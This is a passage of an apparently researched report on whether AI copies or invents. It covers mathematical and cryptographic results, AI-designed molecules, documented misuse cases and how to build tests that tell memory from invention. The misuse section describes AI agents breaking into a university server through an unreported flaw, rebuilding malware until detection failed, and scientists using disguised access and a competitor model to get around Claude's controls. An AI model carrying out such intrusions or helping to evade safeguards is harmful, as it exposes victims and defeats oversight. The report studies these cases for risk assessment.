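Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final. The counterexample is a map defined by three formulas. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point, is −2 everywhere, so it meets the conjecture's condition. But it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it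 lacks the inverse that the conjecture predicts.

Anyone who knows some calculus can check the counterexample by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with proof-checking software on the day of the announcement. They also report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. These credits don't show how much Alpöge steered the model.

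Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calculated that 1,299 equations must hold at once, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. People worked out a geometric explanation only afterwards. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that one can check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." An attacker with a working attack might not care why it works.

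### An answer to a different question

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and about n³ for finding the shortest route between every pair of n places. For decades, researchers had managed only speed-ups too small to lower these exponents. Many had assumed that they couldn't be lowered, and used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too.

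Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the running-time exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*. This refutes the assumptions that the exponents could not go below 2 and 3, but the practical gain is negligible. For 3SUM on a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.02, so the new method would save less than 2% of the steps even before counting any overheads.

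Claude found the central algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to look into open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It produced 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) with no human input. The request can't have contained the hardest part of the discovery, because the employee had asked for something else.

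The algorithm still depended heavily on earlier human work, including an algebraic identity from 1981, a multiplication method from 1982, and the many connections between problems that theorists had built to show that those problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities and failed. After Anthropic shared the algorithm, the two researchers simplified, strengthened and extended it. An Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

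### How much did the people matter?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, looks like a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that, by his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The proof he released is about 17 million lines of code, which is too much for anyone to read in a day, but software could check it. The next day the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

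The expert hypothesis predicts this, since a specialist chose the direction and recognised the good idea. The unit distance and 3SUM results fit the autonomy hypothesis better. All of these results count against a general version of the copying hypothesis, that AI can't produce anything without precedent.

None of the four results shows what a beginner could have done. The people involved were mathematicians or worked at AI companies, and the unit distance and 3SUM results came from models that the public couldn't use. A beginner with the same model could have typed in Erdős's question, but would have had trouble telling a correct proof from a wrong one. Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. A beginner would need an expert or a program to check the answer.

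### Old software and new weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is closer to dangerous work because breaking a widely used code could do real harm. Two kinds of result from 2026 show the difference between adapting known methods and inventing new ones.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. The public record for factoring a set of RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19. Their AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. The approach was already known. Anyone can check each result by multiplying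 the two factors.

Adapting known methods can still have serious consequences. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Engineering that would have been slow and tedious for people had become easy enough to try.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports more original results. Researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

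On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers don't share the weaknesses. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC had told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

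Two companies reached such findings separately, which suggests that the findings didn't depend on one lucky run. But the statement doesn't include how much of the work the models did by themselves, so the findings can't be used to decide between the expert hypothesis and the autonomy hypothesis. A weakness in the mathematics also may not lead to a working attack. The findings are new knowledge about systems in use, but outsiders can't tell whether they amount to a new harmful capability.

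### Good judgement or good ideas?

Research also involves work such as deciding which experiment to run, and a solved problem doesn't show how well AI does that work. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested it on eight problems in AI research. The models and 24 human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming, so programming skill couldn't decide the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

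However, the models' progress came from "shallow and moderate optimization rather than novel ideas". The researchers also supplied the problems, so the test did not measure whether the models could choose a good one, an ability Polanyi regarded as a central part of scientific skill. The results show AI becoming very good at improving things within a known framework.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues asked expert reviewers to rate ideas for research on language models before anyone had tried them. The reviewers rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human specialists, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either the AI or a specialist. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then judged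 the finished work. The AI's ideas lost significantly more of their original score than the human ones on every measure, including novelty, and their lead disappeared.

The AI in Si's study was a 2024 model, and the best models now may choose better. But the lesson about judging ideas on paper applies whichever model is used. Anthropic's graders and OpenAI's pandemic experts had to judge biological ideas that nobody could safely try. If those ideas are like the ones in Si's study, some that impressed reviewers would have disappointed them in practice.

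### New molecules and many failures

In biology, the clearest examples of AI producing something new come from specialised design tools, and people still had to make and test the designs.

In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate more than 36 million possible compounds. They made 24, and seven worked against bacteria in the laboratory. Proteins designed to attach to a chosen target can have higher success rates. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target.

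In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The team modelled the designs on a well-studied natural virus, so the work falls between adapting a known design and inventing a new one.

A few months earlier, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2025) had concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could design relatively simple things such as individual molecules, but none could design a new virus from scratch. The Academies attributed this partly to a lack of suitable data, and stressed that someone still has to turn a digital design into something physical. The work on bacterial viruses came closer to designing a new virus from scratch, but it doesn't overturn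 that conclusion, because the designs had a natural template and the team did the laboratory work.

### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

AI has produced more new results in mathematics and software than in biology, and one explanation is that their answers are faster to check. Most new ideas fail. If each attempt takes time g to generate and c to check, and succeeds with probability p, the average time per success is (g + c)/p. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is right. If a computer can test each idea in a minute, checking takes about 17 hours on average. If each test takes two weeks in a laboratory and the tests run one after another, checking takes about 38 years. Fast, automatic checking also helps developers train models, because a program can reward correct answers.

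The other part of the formula is p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Gowers has suggested measuring how hard a proof is by something like 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest hint that would let an expert finish the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. Without the hint, someone might have to try all 2^k possible hints of that length. There are about 1,000 possible 10-bit hints and about a trillion possible 40-bit hints.

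For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample", which carries about one bit of information. Gowers, who said he was "speculating wildly", guessed that the whole hint was fairly short. If he is right, AI may so far have been making discoveries that were a short but unlikely step from what people already knew. A laboratory could search for only the very shortest of these steps, unless the AI's guesses were much better than chance.

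Easy checking alone doesn't explain several of the cases. People have been able to check candidate counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture by computer for decades, but none of them found one. Finding one also required something that could suggest a good candidate. Models made progress on TasteVal's tasks, which are also easy to check, but without novel ideas.

The unit distance proof is also a problem for the theory, because no computer checked it before it reached the mathematicians, and experts had to read it. Victor Wang, another of the nine, noted that the final argument fitted into a few pages and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Checking the proof therefore took little effort compared with running a laboratory experiment, but it wasn't automatic.

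Claude helped to find two results in cryptography, an attack on the HAWK scheme and a result on AES. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), outsiders can easily verify the HAWK attack by running code for a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, but the AES result is harder to check. Even a proof in Lean may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

The strongest evidence against the theory comes from biology, where AI has produced working antibiotics and viral genomes even though each trial needed physical work. Krishnan's team reduced this work by ruling out nearly all of its candidates by computer, and King's team needed only a few hundred tests. Both teams also used AI trained on large amounts of biological data, which raised p. AI can therefore produce original results even when checking is slow, though slow checking makes this harder.

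The public record would favour mathematics over biology even if AI were equally inventive in both. A mathematical counterexample that is easy to check can become famous within a day, while an equally original idea in biology might not be tested for years.

If the cost of trials is the main obstacle, AI could begin to produce more new results in biology without having better ideas. Automated laboratories could run more trials at once, or computer predictions could become accurate enough to replace many of them. OpenAI's Critical tests partly measure whether predictions can replace trials. GPT-6 Astra failed all four, which suggests that general-purpose models couldn't yet replace those trials in September 2026.

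## What recorded misuse shows

Attackers have good reason to hide how they use AI, unlike mathematicians, who publish what they discover with it. Most public knowledge about attackers comes from companies that caught them, either AI developers checking their users' activity or security firms investigating break-ins. Courts and intelligence agencies add a few cases. These records describe real attackers and real targets, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show what the same people would have done without AI.

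| Case | Who | What the AI did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware for sale, 2025 | One person with few technical skills | Wrote the parts the seller couldn't | Replicating |
| Mass data theft, 2026 | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Replicating |
| Espionage in Ukraine and Europe, 2026 | A Russian state-linked group | Ran much of the operation and rebuilt malware | Adapting |
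| Attack on a login check, 2026 | Established criminals | Probably helped find the flaw and build the attack | Originating |
| Attack on political websites, 2026 | A lone activist | Helped build an attack on an undocumented flaw | Originating |
| Research on security products, 2026 | A Chinese-speaking group including two students | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock | Originating |
| Break-in at a university, 2026 | Suspected China-linked hackers | Found and used an unknown flaw | Originating |

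### Unskilled attackers

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal in Britain who had used Claude to write ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. Work like this used to take years of training, and the company judged that the seller couldn't build or repair the main parts without AI. Ransomware has existed since 1989, so the seller was copying known work.

In a similar case, the Tokyo District Court gave a suspended prison sentence in October 2024 to a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used chatbots to make malware.

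Both cases suggest that AI can make up for a novice's lack of skill when the task is writing code. Active Site's trial did not show the same for laboratory work. AI may increase harm less than it increases skill, because novices who only wanted to attack somebody could already rent ready-made ransomware.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, makes the broader claim that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. One of its main examples is a French-speaking activist who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a service for looking up supporters of a political movement by name.

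The activist did work that would once have needed a team. But they may already have been a good programmer, so the case is better evidence that AI replaces extra staff than that it turns a beginner into an expert.

### Known methods, faster

Skilled groups have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and to more victims. The Russian group in the table targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic considers the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Such adaptation weakens defences that rely on traces of earlier attacks. People stepped in mainly to improve the automated workflows.

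Criminals have made similar gains. In 2025, a group used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. In 2026, one ShinyHunters affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

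Anthropic concludes that none of the computer attacks it describes depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers still got in through stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, but AI greatly reduced the work involved. OpenAI similarly found in its October 2025 threat report that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster.

An AI system can carry out attacks on its own without inventing new kinds of attack. In November 2026, Google reported an AI framework that wrote and launched attacks in real operations. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the framework needed no human input, but the flaws it used already had patches. It was therefore copying or adapting known work.

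An attack can also be new without AI having invented anything. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that changes its behaviour while running, and called it novel. Malware that uses a language model is a new kind of tool, but people may have come up with the idea themselves.

The copying hypothesis correctly predicts that most recorded misuse would consist of known attacks. But it also includes the claim that AI doesn't help experts, whereas professional spies and established criminals seem to find AI very useful. The popularity of old methods doesn't show that AI can't invent new ones. Like the terrorist groups that kept using guns and bombs, hackers have little reason to look for something new while stolen passwords still work.

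### Flaws that nobody had reported

In May 2026, Google reported an attack on an unknown software flaw, the first such attack that it believed someone had developed with AI. Established criminals planned to use it on a large scale to get past the second step of a login, although they would still have needed valid passwords. Google told the software's maker, which released a fix. The criminals' mistakes had probably also hindered their plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

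Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) expresses high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and build the attack. The attack's code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the attack. Google also argues that language models are good at noticing this type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which ordinary scanning tools tend to miss. This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw but doesn't prove it.

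The French-speaking activist also used an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. Anthropic could see Claude helping to develop and correct the attack, which is more direct evidence than the style of the code. But its account doesn't make clear whether the activist or the model first found the flaw.

The Chinese-speaking group went further and automated the search for unknown flaws. Two members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group's AI agents examined security products and network equipment, tested possible attacks on laboratory copies, and kept working while the students were away. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month, and the group confirmed several in a major security product.

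The students had relevant training, so the case fits the expert hypothesis better than the idea that anyone can now do this. The group also tried to attack several governments' equipment, targeting products for which it had working attacks. It is less clear whether any of the new flaws got it into a victim's network. In its hands-on intrusions, the group often got in through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels.

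These cases count as originating, but they are consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody relied on an entirely new technique, because a previously unknown flaw can still be of a familiar type.

### The university break-in

The best-documented case of attackers using a flaw that AI had found began on September 8, 2026. Amazon's security team discovered it because the operator had left the control panel for a group of AI agents on the internet without a password. The panel contained the operator's instructions and a log of the agents' actions, so Amazon could see who had made each decision.

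*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that an operator gave AI agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and the goal of gaining control of a machine. The agents then spent nearly a day trying known methods without success. At one university, they spent about 16 hours on one server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords.

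The agents then turned to a program that researchers use to label medical scans and found a flaw in it that nobody had reported. They went from mapping how the program worked to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the same flaw to take full control of the server.

The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the maintainers of the software, MONAI Label, confirmed the flaw. Amazon linked the agents' operator to China with moderate confidence, but didn't identify a group or show that a government was involved. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists the flaw as one that attackers have used, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026). The listing may not be independent confirmation, since CISA could be relying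 on Amazon's evidence.

This case supports the autonomy hypothesis. The operator chose the targets and the goal, and the agents chose the methods, including the new one. The operator's skill is unknown, but an expert would be unlikely to leave the control panel open.

The program was also a much easier target than the browsers and operating systems in OpenAI's tests. It required no login by default, its latest release was from 2024, and the flaw was of a type programmers have known about for decades. A competent human tester might have found it quickly. The agents may have succeeded because they could keep trying through a day of failures, at little cost, until they reached something few people had checked.

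The operator stepped in for one session and gave the agents a route into a second university's network. Amazon believes the attacker had broken into that university through the same flaw but hasn't confirmed it. If so, the attackers were already reusing a method they had invented.

### Bombs and rockets

The known role of chatbots in physical attacks has been small. On January 1, 2025, a serving US special forces soldier with years of military training blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had also given him warnings.

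In May 2025, a man died while bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. According to a federal criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber had asked an AI program about explosives. The complaint also accused the accomplice of supplying him with chemicals, which a chatbot could not have done. People have been able to find bomb-making instructions in print and online for decades, so AI probably saved him some searching but made little difference to what he could do.

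Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in October 2026 that his officers had caught would-be attackers who were using AI. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), the attackers were trying to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The published accounts of the speech contain no information on how much the AI helped them.

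Weapons engineers have used AI more heavily. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Guided rockets aren't new, and the group already had the hardware and some expertise. AI filled a gap in its software skills, but the group still had to test the weapon in the real world, and each failed test uses up a rocket.

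### Biological misuse

MI5 head McCallum's greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, which covers both copying and inventing. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he said this had not yet happened. He also worried that AI could give fairly unsophisticated people new capabilities if governments failed to set effective guardrails. MI5 now hosts an AI Threat Assessment Centre, meant to "separate the bluster from the realities", as quoted in Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

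The national security experts in a September 2026 survey also worried most about less-skilled people and states. Seventy percent of them thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

The five biological cases that Anthropic published that month look different. All involved working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Their projects could lead to medicines as well as weapons, and they had used Claude through disguised access from countries where it isn't available.

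| Research | Claude's contribution |
|---|---|
| Changing a mosquito-borne virus | Refused the original request, later helped to edit research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with study planning and data analysis, using weaker models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis |
| Two projects on venoms and toxins | Helped with computational design, largely without being blocked |

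Anthropic estimated that Claude gave the bird flu researcher only limited help. The toxin projects are more relevant to whether AI helps people invent new kinds of dangerous work, because they involved new compounds. Claude's filters worked as intended but mostly let these projects through, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic now thinks it can safely provide the most advanced biological help only to users it has checked.

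None of the five cases shows that anyone made a weapon, new or old. Anthropic calls them evidence of dual-use research by scientists who are linked to hostile states and evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats". The cases show that trained people want AI's help with new and potentially dangerous biology, so safeguards designed only to stop novices would miss them.

### What the records miss

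AI companies can only see how people use their own models. Google didn't think the criminals in its May case had used Gemini, so it had to infer AI's role from the code. In the first of Anthropic's biology cases, the scientists' access provider began sending a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse, leaving Anthropic with a record of the milder ones. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer may leave no record with any company.

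The records also contain more careless attackers than careful ones. Amazon learned of the university break-in from an unprotected control panel, and in Google's case the use of AI was revealed by notes that a more careful criminal would have deleted. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for computer attacks and found that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI agents, not in technical skill. But the most skilled attackers may be missing from the data because nobody caught them.

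New methods are also harder to recognise. Detection systems are based on earlier misuse, and an investigator who finds an unfamiliar attack may be unable to tell that AI was involved. Observers can also differ widely in what they have seen. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had seen attackers use AI only on known flaws, and Amazon published evidence that attackers had used it on a new one.

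Another bias works in the opposite direction. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so the number of original attacks in the table at the start of this section doesn't show how common such attacks are. Companies also have a commercial interest in publishing dramatic cases, particularly if they sell security products.

The records are out of date too. The computer attacks in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos, so we can learn little from these attacks about what attackers could do with the best models of late 2026.

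For these reasons, an empty record is weak evidence. Suppose each original attack made with AI had a 10% chance of being noticed, correctly linked to AI and published. If ten such attacks had happened, the chance that none would be on record would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 30 attacks, it would fall to about 4%. The 10% is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much lower.

In computer security, one well-documented case shows that AI can find a new way into a real victim's network. There is no public case of AI helping anyone make a biological weapon, whether known or new. A biological attack that killed thousands would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is fairly good evidence that nobody has used AI to carry one out. It is much weaker evidence about failed attempts, or about what a secret state programme may have achieved.

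## How to build a test that separates copying from inventing

The AI agents that broke into an East Asian university used a flaw that nobody had reported, so they can't have looked it up. Tests of AI rarely offer that certainty, because a model can write the same answer whether it remembers a solution or works one out, and a grader who sees only the answer can't tell which it did.

Many answers also fall between memory and invention. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom follow the mathematician Terence Tao in describing a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research. A good test would show where on this spectrum an answer lies.

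### Catching a model that remembers

One approach is to look for signs that a model has memorised the test questions. In an early example cited in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), GPT-4 had to guess a missing answer option in questions from a well-known multiple-choice test, and got it word for word 57% of the time. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a newer method, which measures a model's confidence about a question with and without extra examples. The examples usually raise its confidence on questions it hasn't seen, but lower it on memorised ones because they disrupt its recall. This method requires the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide to outsiders.

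These methods look for copies of the test, but a model can also benefit from training on questions that closely resemble those in the test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates". These pose the same problem in different words, or a more general problem whose solution would also solve the test question. At least 76% of the problems in one programming test had such a duplicate, as did every problem in another. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

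Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models on duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning test, at about the rate duplicates occur naturally. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Across their experiments, scores on related tests mostly didn't improve, although the related test in this experiment was so hard for Olmo 3 that it could have missed a small gain. A model can therefore improve on questions it has never seen without getting much better at the skill they are meant to measure.

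### Questions newer than the model

Test designers can use tasks that appeared after the model's training data ends, or they can rewrite old tasks. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) sorts the remedies for contamination into these two groups. OpenAI took the first approach with recent software flaws, and scores fell sharply.

Changing the numbers in an old problem stops a model from reciting the answer, but the model may still remember the method. A question with a recent date can also be an old question reworded. Comparing the date with the model's stated cutoff may be unreliable too, since the model's knowledge can end at a different point. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that even problems unpublished at first may enter training data over time.

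### Answers that nobody has published

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first ten problems in February and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could take part, so no one could verify that the AI systems had worked without human help.

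For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and about 30 specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that at least one system solved seven of the ten problems, counting solutions that needed only minor corrections. One solution took a novel approach that impressed the referees. By contrast, three systems solved one problem by translating a proof its contributor had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions reused the paper's phrasing line by line without citing it.

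So keeping the answer secret doesn't help much if a very similar one is public. The organisers had tried to prevent this by testing candidate problems on AI models beforehand, but they missed this one. Wang (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said the unsolved problems weren't necessarily harder than the others but were further from published work.

In October, First Proof (2026) reported that the best system had solved nine of ten new problems. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, at a total cost of $36. This is strong evidence that AI can work out results it hasn't read. But somebody had already solved each problem in at most 12 pages, so the test couldn't include problems that nobody had been able to solve.

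A test can include unsolved problems if it doesn't need an answer key. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026 and had a program check every proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other AI systems solved none.

The drop from seven in ten to two in 68 may reflect more than the difference between copying and inventing. Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, and some may have no proof that anyone could find with current methods. An open problem also doesn't completely rule out copying, since the answer may already be in an overlooked old paper. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) uses randomly sampled conjectures, which should represent typical open problems better than a hand-picked set does.

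### How far from the nearest known example?

Williams's remark suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give a model tasks that differ by increasing amounts from the closest published example and measure how quickly its score falls. A model that mostly copies should do well on the tasks most like published examples and badly on the rest.

The tasks would have to be equally difficult at every distance, or scores might fall only because the tasks got harder. First Proof asked its contributors to estimate how difficult their problems were, for example by how long they took to solve, and researchers could use such estimates to match tasks by difficulty.

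Distance is harder to measure. Spiesberger and colleagues found that a model's score barely changed when it was trained on the text that looked most similar to the test questions but contained no true duplicates. Test builders have to judge whether solving one problem would be enough to solve the other. The AI judge in that study missed about 30% of one kind of duplicate. Outsiders also can't search for the nearest example unless the developer publishes its training data, and the developers of the strongest models don't.

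### Marking novelty separately

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that current mathematical AI systems check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is new. A proof-checking program accepts a correct proof whether it is copied or original. OpenAI's test of new methods in computational biology scores novelty separately from accuracy, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Referees thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Poor attribution is a useful warning sign, but a model can cite everything properly without having a new idea, or cite badly and still have one.

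A test could also compare the sources that different proofs rely on. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that citations in separate AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those in human proofs. If a model takes a different route from the published human proof, it probably didn't copy that proof, but it may have copied the route from another paper.

Even specialists can misjudge what is new. First Proof dropped one candidate problem after an AI search found a published reference from which the answer quickly followed. The contributor had solved the problem and presumably thought the result was new. Judging novelty in weapons research would be harder still, because some earlier work is secret, and even a reviewer who had read every public paper couldn't be sure that a state programme hadn't already done the same thing.

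### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Examiners could then check the model's answer against a known theory that the model had never seen.

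In January, Zahavy (2026) argued in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models might derive the consequences of Einstein's premises but couldn't come up with the premises, because there was too little data to infer them from. The mathematical discoveries later in the year don't settle whether models can come up with such premises, since they answered questions that people had already asked. First Proof doesn't test this either, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting new conjectures or definitions.

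Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Researchers have to train a model from scratch on old text instead, and later facts still get in. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie on text from before 1931, but it still learned some details of the Second World War, even though their *Introducing talkie* describes models of this kind as free of contamination "by construction".

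Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their data more strictly, and their model showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of the later events they asked about. They traced two of the leaks, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that a library had catalogued under the year the series began. Such errors hardly matter for most questions, but a single misdated physics journal could ruin a test on general relativity.

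These models are also weak. The 1913 model could give correct information about only a fifth of the earlier events, and talkie's correct computer programs were all single lines or small changes to examples. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, that would be little evidence about whether a stronger one could. Both models learned mainly from English texts, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German.

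The wording of the question could also reveal part of the answer. If we ask for a theory that makes gravity consistent with special relativity, we have already told the model which problem to work on. General relativity is also only one discovery. Levine and colleagues suggest others, such as the helicopter and photocopying, and a few dozen of these would make a much better test.

### The full comparison

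These remedies concern what a model can do. To find out what people can do with it, researchers would need to give known and new tasks to both novices and experts, with and without AI. That makes eight groups, and the AI would also attempt both kinds of task on its own. The three hypotheses about AI then predict different results.

| Result | Copying hypothesis | Expert hypothesis | Autonomy hypothesis |
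|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' gain from AI on known tasks | Yes | Possible | Yes |
| Novices' gain from AI on new tasks | No | Little | Yes |
| Experts' gain from AI on new tasks | No | Yes | Yes, unless they could manage without it |
| AI alone on new tasks | Fails | Does worse than experts with AI | Succeeds |

Packing puzzles would make a harmless version of the test. The aim is to fit a set of shapes into the smallest possible box, and a computer can check any answer. The known task would be to match a published record, and the new task would be to beat one. But a record may already be the best possible packing, in which case everyone would fail the new task however good the AI was. The organisers could avoid this by finding a better packing first and keeping it secret, as First Proof does with its proofs, though they could then only use records they were able to beat.

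Researchers can randomly assign who gets AI, but not who is an expert. The experts in a trial might also be older or more patient than the novices. The fairest approach is therefore to measure how much AI helps within each group, then compare the experts' gain with the novices'.

### Thirty people or 420

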